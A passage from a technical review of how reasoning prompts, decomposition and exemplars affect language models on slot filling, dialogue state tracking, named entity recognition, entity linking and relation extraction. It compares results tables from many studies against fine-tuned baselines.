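On MTOP, plain chain-of-thought prompting added 0.6 points to slot F1 and the five steps added 1.6, both well within the variation between test sets. The gains on MASSIVE, 3.1 and 5.4 points, look more promising. If the test sets are treated as independent samples, the 5.4-point gain is about twice its standard error, which is only suggestive with three sets. MASSIVE requests also average only 0.73 slots each, so 200 requests contain about 146 slots, and a handful of these can change the score by several points. Comparing the prompts on each test set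 separately would give a clearer answer, but this can't be done from the published averages.

The gains in intent accuracy are far too large to be chance. Nguyen and colleagues report a gain of 25 points on MTOP over the most competitive alternative, but their results include a stronger one, least-to-most prompting, which has the model break the task into simpler questions itself. It reaches 45.67 percent, which reduces the lead to 12 points.

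Another general-purpose method, plan-and-solve prompting, has the model devise a plan and then carry it out. On MASSIVE it reached a slot F1 of 38.07, almost the same as the five steps. It got 29.0 percent of requests entirely right, compared with 25.5 percent for the five steps and 20.7 percent for direct prompting. So it isn't clear that the specially designed steps are better than a plan the model makes itself.

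The five steps had a clearer effect on PaLM, a weaker slot labeller. They raised its slot F1 on MTOP from 7.24 to 13.73, a gain of more than twice the larger standard deviation. The result was still below gpt-3.5-turbo's score with a direct prompt.

Exemplars helped more than reasoning steps did. Adding five solved requests to the direct prompt raised slot F1 from 21.84 to 28.35 on MTOP and from 33.24 to 42.36 on MASSIVE, although the exemplars came from different domains than the test requests. For the five-step prompt on MTOP, using exemplars from the same domains instead raised the score further, from 30.12 to 38.16. One would expect this if the main difficulty is the dataset's conventions. In one of the study's examples, the model was given a reasoning prompt and correctly picked out "music festivals", but labelled it as an event type. MTOP's annotators had used a slot called "category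 event", and nothing in the request indicates which name is right.

RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, reached a slot F1 of 75.17 on MTOP after fine-tuning on requests from the test domains, more than three times the five-step prompt's 23.47. When Nguyen and colleagues trained it only on other domains, its slot F1 was 12.68, so prompting was the better choice in that setting. RoBERTa also got none of the intents right, because few of the intents it had learned occurred in the test domains.

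### Moving and removing steps

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the order of the steps and removed them one at a time, using MASSIVE without exemplars.

| Version | Slot F1 | Requests entirely right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps in order | 38.66 | 25.50 |
| Slots before intent | 32.11 | 18.00 |
| Key phrases before everything else | 27.14 | 16.50 |
| No meaning graph | 33.68 | 18.00 |
| No intent step | 27.66 | 14.50 |
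| No separate step for key phrases | 34.63 | 23.00 |
| No separate step for slot names | 32.92 | 21.83 |
| Direct prompting, for comparison | 33.24 | 20.67 |

Every change to the full method lowered slot F1 below the 36.32 of plain chain-of-thought prompting, and several lowered it below direct prompting. The version that starts with key phrases (the paper calls it "random order") differs from the full method only in the position of that step, but its F1 was 11.5 points lower. Dropping the intent lowered F1 by about as much. One likely reason is that the model isn't given the slot list when it picks phrases, so without the intent it has little information about which parts of a request matter.

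The meaning graph had a similar effect on MTOP. Without it, slot F1 fell from 23.47 to 17.50, below the 21.84 of direct prompting. Intent accuracy barely changed (57.16 percent compared with 57.67), so the graph doesn't explain the large gain in intents, which probably comes from asking for the intent by itself.

These results support identifying the intent first. They also show a risk of decomposed prompting, because a model can't recover from a bad answer to an early sub-question. But they may understate how well shortened prompts can work, since the researchers presumably designed the prompts to be used as a full sequence.

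### Intent first, then a shorter list

*CroPrompt* (Qin, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reduced the procedure to two prompts. With the first, the model chooses one intent from a list. The second includes the chosen intent, the request again and only the slots that belong to that intent, each with a short description, for the model to fill.

SNIPS, the dataset they used, covers requests about music, books, weather and films as well as restaurants. With the full list of slots, "four" and "seven" in the Luigi's request could be labelled as a book rating and the highest possible rating. Once the model has chosen the booking intent, the rating slots are no longer on the list. The shorter list also cut the average prompt length by about half.

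Both prompts tell the model to output only the labels, so it cannot write out a chain of thought in ordinary language. Qin and colleagues nevertheless compare the method with reasoning prompts. The table gives slot F1 on SNIPS without exemplars.

| Model | Direct prompting | Chain of thought | CroPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM 7B | 26.22 | 24.84 | 28.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.03 | 57.80 | 66.52 |
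| GPT-3.5 | 69.02 | 67.92 | 71.79 |
| GPT-4 | 80.39 | 78.64 | 84.66 |

Plain chain-of-thought prompting lowered slot F1 for three of the four models, by 1.1 to 1.8 points, and raised it by 1.8 for Llama. Qin and colleagues report no standard deviations, so these differences could be noise, but they certainly don't suggest a substantial benefit. Asking the models to criticise and revise their own answers also lowered the score for three of the four. CroPrompt improved all four, most of all Llama. (It also has a version that votes over several answers and scores higher still.)

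The gains were larger for whole requests than for slots. GPT-4's sentence accuracy rose from 53.84 percent with direct prompting to 67.00 percent with CroPrompt, while slot F1 rose by 4.3 points. With GPT-3.5, plain chain-of-thought prompting lowered slot F1 by about a point but raised sentence accuracy from 35.75 to 38.92 percent, helped by a 2.5-point gain in intent accuracy.

CroPrompt can still miss slots. In an example printed with the prompts, the user asks to add "United Abominations" to "my rare groove playlist". The model returns only the title, even though the shortened slot list includes the playlist and its owner and gives "my" as an example of an owner.

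### The shorter list or the reasoning?

CroPrompt splits the task into two prompts, states the intent before the slots, and shortens the list. Qin and colleagues ran variants with GPT-3.5 that separate some of the effects of these changes.

| Variant | Slot F1 | Sentence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, both tasks in one answer | 69.02 | 35.75 |
| Two unconnected prompts | 69.30 | 35.46 |
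| Slots first, then intent | 69.30 | 36.03 |
| CroPrompt | 71.79 | 40.96 |
| CroPrompt with the correct intent supplied | 72.48 | 44.14 |

Splitting the task without passing on the intent added only 0.3 points to slot F1. The other 2.5 points of CroPrompt's gain came from stating the intent and shortening the list. No variant included the intent with the full list, so these two effects were not measured separately.

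The direct prompt provides a partial answer, because its output format makes the model write the intent before the slots. GPT-3.5 chose the right intent about as often with this prompt as with CroPrompt (95.51 and 95.66 percent), but its slot F1 was no better than with two unconnected prompts, where it labelled the slots without any intent. Having the intent written down apparently helped little while the model still had to choose from the full list. Most of the 2.5 points probably come from the shorter list, with perhaps a small contribution from repeating the request.

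Supplying the correct intent added another 0.7 points, so better intent detection could not have helped GPT-3.5 much more. When the order is reversed, the software has no intent to shorten the list with, and nearly all of the gain in slot F1 disappears, which fits the same explanation. Intent accuracy was slightly higher in that order, at 96.53 percent.

This is good evidence that very little of GPT-3.5's improvement comes from reasoning. Llama 3 8B is harder to judge because Qin and colleagues didn't run the variants on it. CroPrompt raised its intent accuracy from 80.57 to 93.43 percent, so splitting the task may have helped it as well. Fine-tuning Llama on air-travel requests, a different domain from SNIPS, raised its slot F1 by about 10 points with the direct prompt and 8 points with CroPrompt. With both fine-tuning and CroPrompt, its slot F1 was 74.54.

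### Bookings that change over a conversation

A single request usually states its slot values outright. Over a longer conversation, the assistant has to keep a running record of what the user wants, a task called dialogue state tracking. Suppose the assistant replies that Luigi's is full at seven and offers six or half past eight. The user takes the later time and adds that her sister is coming too. The party has grown from four to five, though nobody has mentioned the number five, and the new time appears only in the assistant's offer. The model has to infer both values, so written reasoning steps should be more useful here than on a single request.

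Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-User Dialogue*, write the update after turn *t* as

$$DS_t = DS_{t-1}\cup\widehat{DS}_t$$

where *DSₜ* is the full set of slots and values so far and the second term on the right contains those the model infers from the latest turn. (Read literally, the formula would keep both seven and half past eight. In practice the new value has to replace the old one.) The usual measure is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns after which every slot in the record is right. It punishes early mistakes heavily. If the model gets the party size wrong in the second of ten turns and never corrects it, it scores 10 percent for that conversation, however well it does on everything else.

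Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Explanation for Dialogue State Tracking*, estimated that nearly 40 percent of the cases in three common datasets require information from more than one turn. In their example, a user chooses "the discounted hotel". An earlier turn shows that this is the York Hotel, and a still earlier one shows that the York Hotel has five stars, so the value of the star-rating slot is five.

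They fine-tuned a version of T5 with 220 million parameters to output each slot value with an explanation. In one version, the explanation consisted of the conversation turns that determined the value, joined together. In a second version, GPT-3 rewrote those turns as a short narrative. On MultiWOZ 2.2, a large set of conversations about services such as hotels, restaurants and trains, joint goal accuracy rose from 56.6 percent without explanations to 57.5 percent with the rewritten ones. On two smaller datasets, the gain was about 3 to 5 points.

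However, the model wrote its explanation after the value, so the explanation could not help it work out the value. Xu and colleagues found that this order worked better than the reverse and that the trained model could skip the explanation. The explanations must have helped during training, perhaps by teaching the model which turns to look at. Nye and colleagues found no such lasting benefit in their scratchpad experiments, so the effect may depend on the task or the model.

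Explanations also didn't clearly help more when a value depended on more turns. In tests with reduced training data, Xu and colleagues compared their model with a similar one trained without explanations. On MultiWOZ, their model's average advantage was 1.6 points for values that depend on one turn, 1.9 for two and 1.7 for three or more. On one of the smaller datasets, the advantages were 16.5, 23.4 and 17.4 points. The gains seem more likely to come from the extra information in training than from improved reasoning.

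*GEM* (Zhu, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses small fine-tuned models to decide which slots a turn affects, then a large language model to find the values, with similar solved examples in its prompt. In one version, the large language model analyses the conversation and writes out its reasoning before it returns the values. The system reached a joint goal accuracy of 65.19 percent on MultiWOZ 2.2, compared with 63.79 for an earlier fine-tuned system and 38.43 for the best approach that left the whole task to a large language model.

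That last gap suggests that a prompted model can often find an individual value but struggles with the complete record. The system also uses fine-tuned parts and retrieved examples, so the overall score doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributes. The reasoning can account for at most part of the 1.4-point lead over the earlier system.

Prompted models score higher when the test covers only one service at a time. In Song and colleagues' tests without exemplars on an earlier version of MultiWOZ, GPT-4o averaged 57.8 percent across five services and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 62.1. For restaurants, they scored 55.1 and 55.8. These scores aren't comparable with the 38.43, which counts an answer as correct only if the slots for all services are right.

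Song and colleagues then added remarks from a second person to the conversations, without changing what the first user wanted. Average accuracy fell by 3.5 points for GPT-4o and 3.3 for Claude, partly because the models took slot values from the second person's remarks. For example, if a friend mentions that she once had a meal at six, a model could enter six as the time for the booking at Luigi's. Having the model first write down who said what might help, but the study didn't test this.

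### Finding a chain of thought without asking for one

Someone has to decide which slots exist before a system can track them. Vukovic, Arps and colleagues (2024) tried to automate this step in *Dialogue Ontology Relation Extraction via Constrained Chain-of-Thought Decoding*. Their model takes a conversation and a list of terms from it, and predicts how the terms are related. For example, "hotel" has the slot "price range", which has the value "cheap". The relations collected from thousands of conversations form an ontology, which is an organised list of services, slots and values.

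The method never asks the model to think step by step. It relies on an earlier finding that a model sometimes produces a chain of thought when its response starts with a less likely token, and that it tends to be more confident in its answer in those cases. The software takes the five most probable first tokens, continues each one by always choosing the most probable next token, and keeps the continuation, or branch, whose answer the model is most confident in.

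Confidence here means how far the model's first choice is ahead of its second. For an answer *a* with *n* tokens in branch *i*, it is

$$\Delta_{i,a}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\in a}\left[p(x_t^{\text{top}})-p(x_t^{\text{next}})\right]$$

where the two probabilities belong to the most likely and second most likely token at each position. If the model gives "price" a probability of 0.7 and "area" 0.2, that token contributes 0.5. The software calculates this for the three parts of each relation, averages over all the relations in a branch, and picks the branch with the highest average.

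The method also uses constrained decoding. Whenever the model starts to write a relation, the software allows only terms on the list for that conversation and kinds of relation that the prompt defines.

Vukovic and colleagues tested Google's small Gemma 2B model on the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset. The training data and the exemplar came from MultiWOZ, so the model had to apply what it had learned to new services. The table gives F1 over the relations found.

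| Decoding | One exemplar | Fine-tuned on MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| Constrained | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| Chain-of-thought branches | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| Both | 9.2 | 13.7 |

Using both improved the scores, but they remained very low. Training on the target dataset gave 37.3, which again shows the value of examples that follow the right conventions. Even this score was limited, partly because the test conversations covered services missing from the training data.

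It is doubtful how much of the improvement comes from reasoning. With one exemplar, the most confident branches often began by restating what kinds of terms and relations the task required, which is loosely a chain of thought. The fine-tuned model gained more from the full method, 2.8 points, but wrote no reasoning. Vukovic and colleagues say the source of its improvement is unclear, but suggest that the constraints stopped it from repeating slot names it had learned from MultiWOZ, such as "reference number", and made it use the terms in its input.

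### Prompted models against fine-tuned ones

Even with CroPrompt, GPT-4 scored well below the best fine-tuned models on SNIPS. GPT-4 had a slot F1 of 84.66 and a sentence accuracy of 67.00 percent, while Wu and colleagues' survey reports 97.7 and 93.5 percent for the fine-tuned models. The survey also covers MixSNIPS, a dataset that joins several SNIPS requests with "and". On MixSNIPS, gpt-3.5-turbo had a slot F1 of 30.0, while several trained models scored about 97. In Qin and colleagues' tests, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 69 on ordinary SNIPS requests. Combined requests are harder, but differences in the prompts and the expected output may also contribute to such a large drop.

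These comparisons also use different models for prompting and fine-tuning. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder, 2025) mostly avoids this problem by testing the same model families both ways on NLU++, a set of banking and hotel requests with 17 kinds of slot. It uses versions trained to follow instructions for prompting, which did better with exemplars, and base versions for fine-tuning. The table gives slot F1.

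| Method | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no exemplars | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Prompted, 1 exemplar | 6.7 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Prompted, 5 exemplars | 23.3 | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Prompted, 10 exemplars | 30.8 | 21.0 | 12.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2,152 requests | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.9 |

The prompted models improved with every increase in exemplars, but ten requests are unlikely to show all 17 kinds of slot, let alone where each one starts and ends. Adding exemplars to the prompt did not help Gemma after fine-tuning, presumably because it had already learned the conventions. None of these prompts included an instruction to reason, and larger models would probably have done better, so the table mainly shows how much small models gain from training on the right dataset.

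A fine-tuned large language model doesn't always beat a specialised tagging model on individual slots. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a system that checks whether pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions correctly. It reports a slot F1 of 91.42 for the system's lightly trained language model and 93.19 for the best of five specialised models. But the language model got 68.90 percent of whole messages right, while none of the specialised models exceeded 65.13 percent. The paper's explanation is that models that tag each word are better at finding exact slot boundaries, while a language model processes the intent and all the slots together.

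Prompted models can match fine-tuned ones at classifying intents, which have no span boundaries. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted without exemplars, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 everyday intents, their scores were almost the same, with Claude at 88.5 percent and RoBERTa at 89.1. On the air-travel queries of ATIS, Claude scored 84.1 percent and RoBERTa 95.9. Part of that gap comes from compound labels such as "flight+airfare", for which Claude often gave plausible combinations that the annotators hadn't used.

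Rodrigues and Vas also split CLINC150's intents between two imaginary apps. A RoBERTa model trained for the first app scored 96.8 percent on that app and zero on the second, because it could only output labels from its training. Claude, given the right list of intents each time, scored about 94 percent on both, but it typically took 981 milliseconds to respond, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa. A chain of thought would add to that delay, which matters for an assistant that people talk to.

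A fine-tuned model can work with more than one set of labels. In *ESAinsTOD*, Teng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 11 datasets with 336 descriptions of services and their slots, including the relevant description in each input. The models learned to follow the description they were given, and Teng and colleagues report better results on services the models hadn't seen in training. For an assistant that takes bookings for many restaurants with different forms, this approach looks more promising than asking a general model to reason about labels it has never seen defined.

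## Named entities and relations: reasoning prompts tested on documents

Most words in a news report or hospital note belong to no entity, so a model has to decide which phrases to label. It also has to find their boundaries, choose their types and judge how they are related. In "American Airlines is a unit of AMR Corp", it should find two organisations and one relation. Reasoning prompts have helped with some of these decisions much more than with others.

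### One question per label

In *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo on named entity recognition (NER) using seven English and Chinese datasets. Their plain prompt asks for entities of every type at once. Their main alternative, a form of decomposed prompting, asks for one type at a time and keeps the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. For the airline sentence, it might ask first for people, then for organisations, then for places.

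They also tried adding a grammatical analysis to these questions, such as the part of speech of each word or a tree showing how the words combine. In one version, they prompted the model to analyse the sentence itself before looking for entities. In another, they used a parser (ordinary software for grammatical analysis) and included its output in the prompt. The table gives F1 without exemplars. Ranges cover the different kinds of analysis.

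| Prompt | ACE05 (English) | PowerPlantFlat | OntoNotes 4 | MSRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.12 | 27.85 | 33.74 | 45.51 |
| One question per label | 34.37 | 36.57 | 37.45 | 48.60 |
| Same, "analyse first" at the start of the prompt | 33.2–34.3 | 36.2–38.2 | 35.9–38.3 | 45.6–47.5 |
| Same, "analyse first" at the end of the prompt | 21.4–29.4 | 31.1–36.2 | 36.8–39.0 | 44.4–48.7 |
| Same, with a parser's analysis | 33.0–34.3 | 36.5–39.8 | 37.6–39.2 | 48.3–53.7 |
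| Best fine-tuned model | 90.90 | 68.54 | 84.47 | 96.72 |

Asking about one label at a time raised the score on all seven datasets. The gains were largest on two sets of Chinese reports about nuclear power plants, one of which is PowerPlantFlat.

Asking the model to analyse the sentence first helped little and sometimes lowered the score considerably. On ACE05, every kind of analysis lowered the score, by 5 to 13 points when the instruction came at the end of the prompt. Xie and colleagues suspect that an instruction close to the answer makes the model reason more, which would mean that more reasoning made its labels worse here.

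The parser helped more, mainly in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so software that splits a sentence into words also identifies some of the entity boundaries. On the MSRA dataset, this added 5 points.

An error count for OntoNotes 4 shows which decisions improved when the model answered one question per label:

| Error | Plain prompt | One question per label |
|---|---|---|
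| Labelled a phrase that overlaps no entity | 334 | 220 |
| Right span, wrong type | 141 | 150 |
| Span too long | 70 | 54 |
| Span too short | 9 | 27 |
| Missed an entity | 23 | 41 |
| Returned a phrase that isn't in the text | 3 | 36 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from labelling fewer phrases that weren't entities. With the plain prompt, for example, the model once labelled a silver medal as a location. With the reasoning prompt, the model chose the wrong type slightly more often, and it replaced some spans that were too long with spans that were too short. Many of the type errors probably come from the dataset's conventions. In one example, the model labelled the city of Tianjin as a location, but the annotators had a separate label for places with a government.

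Xie and colleagues also combined the parser's analysis with an instruction to use it and a vote over several answers. This reduced the number of overlong spans to 35, for instance by shortening "German athlete Bao Lizzo" to "Bao Lizzo", but the number of wrong types rose again, to 156.

### Explanations in the exemplars

When the prompt contained exemplars, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did worse than the plain prompt every time. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for the exemplars. The table shows F1 with 3, 5 and 10 exemplars, averaged over three randomly chosen sets.

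| Prompt | OntoNotes 4 | PowerPlantFlat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38.7, 44.5, 52.5 | 35.8, 37.4, 41.1 |
| Chain of thought | 34.3, 41.1, 41.9 | 30.6, 34.0, 38.0 |
| Model divides the text into words first | 43.9, 50.7, 56.7 | 37.8, 39.7, 42.5 |
| Parser divides the text into words | 42.5, 47.2, 54.4 | 39.4, 41.1, 42.1 |

Scores varied by several points depending on the exemplars, so most of the individual differences are uncertain. But chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score in all six comparisons, once by more than 10 points, while dividing the text into words raised it in all six. Both prompts make the model write something before it answers, but dividing the text is directly relevant to where an entity starts and ends, and a general explanation may not be. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower scores to how the explanations were written, so better explanations might have reduced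 scores less.

### Checking candidates against a definition

*PromptNER* (Ashok and Lipton, 2023) got much better results from explanations by having the model check candidate phrases against a definition. The prompt starts by defining what does and doesn't count as an entity in the dataset. The model then lists every phrase that might be an entity, with a verdict, a reason and a type. For the airline sentence, one line might read "American Airlines | True | as it is a company (organisation)" and another "unit | False | as it is not the name of a company".

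They tested the prompt on eight sets of sentences from news, biomedicine and other fields, then removed its components one at a time. The table gives the average F1 across the eight sets.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, exemplars, explanations and rejected candidates | 66.4 | 73.6 |
| No explanations | 59.6 | 64.5 |
| No rejected candidates | 52.0 | 67.2 |
| No definition | 47.7 | 55.0 |
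| No exemplars | 34.2 | 51.0 |
| Exemplars with explanations only | 37.8 | 48.1 |
| Exemplars only | 37.1 | 42.4 |

The last two rows compare few-shot chain-of-thought prompting with few-shot direct prompting. Explanations added less than a point for GPT-3.5, which did worse with them on three of the eight sets. They added almost 6 points for GPT-4, which did better with them on seven. They added more in the full prompt, about 7 points for GPT-3.5 and 9 for GPT-4, probably because the model had a definition to apply.

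The results on FewNERD support this explanation. Each part of that dataset counts only certain types as entities, so the definition may have to exclude people, for example. Without explanations, GPT-3.5's score fell from 62.3 to 42.4.

The model writes "True" or "False" before it gives the reason, so the explanations can't work quite like the steps of a sum. A reason can still affect the type, which comes last, and the verdicts on later phrases. The reasons in the exemplars also show the model how to apply the definition.

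The table probably exaggerates the value of describing the types, because the definition also lists them, and without it the model has to guess the list from a few exemplars. Belfadel, Gagnant and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text*, ran a cleaner test on 80 French reports of power-grid incidents. Their basic prompt already named every type, and adding a description of each raised Gemma 3 27B's F1 from 42 to 57 for exact entities and from 51 to 70 for relations, with no instruction to reason.

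PromptNER with GPT-4 reached an F1 of 83.5 on CoNLL, a standard set of news stories, compared with 79.2 for the best earlier method that used only a few examples. That lead is smaller than the variation between runs. Models fine-tuned on the whole dataset score 91 to 94.

Some of the remaining errors are matters of opinion. Ashok and Lipton took 100 sentences in which GPT-4 and the annotators had found different entities, and asked other people to compare the two lists without knowing which was which. These raters preferred the annotators' list 56 percent of the time and GPT-4's 33 percent, but for sentences about politics they preferred GPT-4's 60 percent of the time.

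### Asking questions about a first draft

A model can also review its labels after making them. In *DE-NER* (Zhang and Liu, 2026), GPT-3.5 first drafts a list of entities. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, then generates two to four questions about the draft, such as whether a name could have another type or whether an entity is missing. GPT-3.5 answers each question from the sentence and then writes a final list.

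On CoNLL, four questions raised F1 from 70.6 to 74.4. The gain was very uneven:

| Type | Plain prompt | After four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 91.2 | 94.2 |
| Location | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| Organisation | 58.9 | 65.1 |
| Miscellaneous | 21.2 | 49.1 |

The miscellaneous type covers names that aren't people, places or organisations, such as nationalities and events. It's the least clearly defined of the four types, so it makes sense that questions about type helped most there. But F1 for a single type also depends on finding the right spans, so better span detection could account for some of the gain.

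Zhang and Liu trained the questioning model on conversations that led to reliable answers. The training added about 2 points on CoNLL but only 0.2 on GENIA, a set of biomedical texts, where F1 was 47.7 with the plain prompt, 51.5 with questions from the untrained model and 51.7 with questions from the trained one. With GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-3.5, the whole method added only 0.7 points on CoNLL.

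When Mistral 7B also gave the answers, the trained questions lowered its score from 36.9 to 25.6. Zhang and Liu attribute the drop to the model's small size, but untrained questions had raised the same model's score to 48.6, so size can't be the whole explanation. They didn't compare the method with an ordinary chain of thought, or with other ways of using the same number of calls.

### Finding the right encyclopedia entry

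In entity linking, the model takes a name already marked in the text and identifies its entry in a reference work. This is easy for "American Airlines", but many names are ambiguous or obscure.

Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026), in *Think Before You Link*, tested this on texts with images in five Asian languages. The model had to give the title of the matching English Wikipedia article. They compared two versions of Qwen3-VL, one trained to reason at length and one trained only to follow instructions, each with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy for the versions with 8 billion parameters.

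| Model | No search | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 83.5 | 78.6 | 82.9 |
| Reasoning | 84.2 | 85.8 | 87.9 |

Reasoning alone added less than a point, and searching alone made the results worse. Only the reasoning model gained from the search tool. It searched once or twice per name and usually refined its query, while the model without reasoning searched three to five times and often repeated its queries.

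For rare entities, access to information mattered more than reasoning. On entities with Wikipedia articles in very few languages, the reasoning model did no better than the instruction-following model when neither could search. Semantic search raised the reasoning model's accuracy on these entities by 18.8 points. Keyword search raised the instruction-following model's accuracy on them by 12.6 points, although it lowered that model's overall score.

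In 72 percent of the best system's errors, the right article never appeared in the search results. For example, one text contained a single character that Japanese newspapers use for the United States, but the model misread it as a surname and searched for "Mi surname" instead of the country. In another 23.5 percent of errors, the search found the right article, but the model rejected it.

These results compare two separately trained models, so they don't show the effect of prompting a model to reason. They resemble the earlier finding that longer thinking helped GPT-5 mini with hard-to-find facts only when it could search.

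### Reasons for a known relation

In most of the relation studies, the two entities are already marked, so the model only has to identify the relation between them or the absence of one.

*GPT-RE* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-3 exemplars with reasons attached. For each test sentence, the method picks the most similar sentences from the training data. It then gives GPT-3 each of these with its correct label and prompts the model to list the clues that lead to that label. For the airline sentence, one clue might be the words "a unit of", which show that one company belongs to the other. Each exemplar in the final prompt contains both the label and these clues.

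Generating reasons from a known label avoids chains that end in the wrong answer, but it also means that GPT-3 generates each reason to fit a label it was given. Wan and colleagues' formula for the final prediction includes reasons for the exemplars but none for the new sentence, so these reasons seem to work more as extra information about the labels than as steps towards an answer.

The exemplars were chosen in two ways. One used general sentence similarity, with the names of the two entities added to the sentence. The other used a model fine-tuned on relation extraction to compare sentences by the relation they express. The table gives F1, with the number of exemplars in brackets.

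| Test and choice of exemplars | No reasons | Same number, with reasons | More exemplars, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval, sentence similarity | 77.49 (15) | 79.88 (15) | 81.02 (30) |
| SemEval, fine-tuned model | 91.11 (15) | 91.82 (15) | 91.90 (25) |
| TACRED, sentence similarity | 31.58 (10) | 33.18 (10) | 37.44 (15) |
| TACRED, fine-tuned model | 70.38 (10) | 70.97 (10) | 72.14 (15) |

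Adding reasons raised the score by 1.6 to 2.4 points with the weaker exemplars and by less than one point with the better ones. The reasons also took up room in the prompt, which could hold only about 4,000 tokens. Using that room for more exemplars instead gave a higher score in all four cases.

The choice of exemplars mattered far more than either. On TACRED, a set of news and web texts, F1 was 32.5 with random exemplars and 72.1 with exemplars chosen by the fine-tuned model.

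### Three kinds of explanation for clinical notes

*Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (Aidynkyzy, Dikenelli and colleagues, 2026) compared several reasoning prompts on hospital notes in English and in a Turkish translation. The model had to choose one of eight relations, such as "treatment improves medical problem" or "test reveals medical problem". For each of the 500 test sentences, it was given five examples that a similarity model had selected based on their entities and relations.

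They attached three kinds of explanation to these exemplars. The first is Wan and colleagues' list of clues. In the second, the model writes one question for each possible relation, answers them all and draws a conclusion. The third gives the label and then restates it with the two entities filled in, as in "the treatment 'beta blocker' is administered for the problem 'hypertension'". The table gives F1 × 100.

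| Language | Explanation | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 90.6 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 90.6 |
| English | Clues | 86.6 | 86.6 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| English | Questions | 83.8 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| English | Label restated | 89.4 | 90.4 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| Turkish | None | 87.0 | 84.4 | 71.2 | 85.2 |
| Turkish | Clues | 85.2 | 81.0 | 70.2 | 78.2 |
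| Turkish | Questions | 84.0 | 78.8 | 73.4 | 65.4 |
| Turkish | Label restated | 86.4 | 85.6 | 74.4 | 85.8 |

Clues lowered the score in seven of eight cases and questions lowered it in six, by almost 20 points for DeepSeek V3 in Turkish. Restating the label raised the score in six of eight cases, mostly by a point or two, which is equivalent to 5 to 10 sentences. Unlike the other two, the restatement contains no real reasoning, but it may help by showing which entity plays which part in the relation.

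A printed example suggests why the questions worked poorly. In its sentence, further testing revealed a hormone disorder, "as evidenced by" a raised hormone level. The model answers yes to three of its eight questions: the test revealed the problem, the test investigated the problem, and one problem indicates another. All three answers are reasonable, so they don't determine the label. The exemplar then ends with the relation "test reveals medical problem", which is the label the model already had.

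Explanations helped more when the exemplars were worse. The models scored higher in seven of eight cases, by about 6 points on average, with a fixed set of randomly chosen exemplars and hand-written reasoning steps than with random exemplars and no steps. This comparison is less controlled, because the prompt with steps also explains how to approach the task. But the result fits Wan and colleagues' finding that adding reasoning helps more when exemplars are less relevant.

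Without exemplars, reasoning prompts made almost no difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 79.8 in English with direct prompting and 80.2 with a reasoning prompt. In Turkish, it scored 77.2 and 76.8. Wang, Zhao and Petzold (2023), whose study of the original English dataset is reviewed by Aidynkyzy and colleagues, also found no gain from zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. With a reasoning prompt, five exemplars raised GPT-3.5's score from 68 to 84.

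The prompted models beat the fine-tuned ones that Aidynkyzy and colleagues trained, which did not happen in most of the slot labelling studies. PURE, a small model designed for relation extraction, scored about 74 in English after training on 1,500 examples and 84.6 with nearly 14,000.

### Pairs with no relation

Every pair in the clinical test has one of the eight relations, which makes the task much easier than extraction from a whole document. Most pairs of entities in a document have no relation that the dataset covers, but prompted models tend to assign them one anyway.

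Wan and colleagues' datasets show how much this matters. The second column gives the share of pairs with no relation, and the others give GPT-3's F1 without reasons.

| Dataset | No relation (%) | Random exemplars | Exemplars chosen by a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 17.4 | 70.0 | 91.9 |
| TACRED | 79.4 | 32.5 | 72.1 |
| SciERC | 90.2 | 17.9 | 69.0 |
| ACE05 | 95.6 | 9.0 | 68.7 |

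With random exemplars, the score falls steeply as unrelated pairs become more common, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Well-chosen exemplars recover most of the loss, partly because they include similar pairs that annotators had marked as unrelated. Wan and colleagues also had GPT-3 explain why such pairs fit none of the labels. Because of the cost, they tested explanations only on SemEval and TACRED, not on the two datasets where unrelated pairs are most common.

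Ma, Li and Zhang (2023) designed a method in which each reasoning chain cites the evidence in the text for a relation. A language model writes a chain for every training example, guided by a few human-written chains for each relation. The software then adds the most similar examples of each relation to the prompt.

*Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) applied this method to abstracts of papers on language processing, using GPT-5 mini. The dataset has nine relations, such as a method being used for a task, and about 90 percent of the entity pairs have none of them. The method's recall, averaged over the labels, was 64 percent, but its precision was only 21 percent and its F1 was 23.8. A fine-tuned T5 with 3 billion parameters reached an F1 of 74.1.

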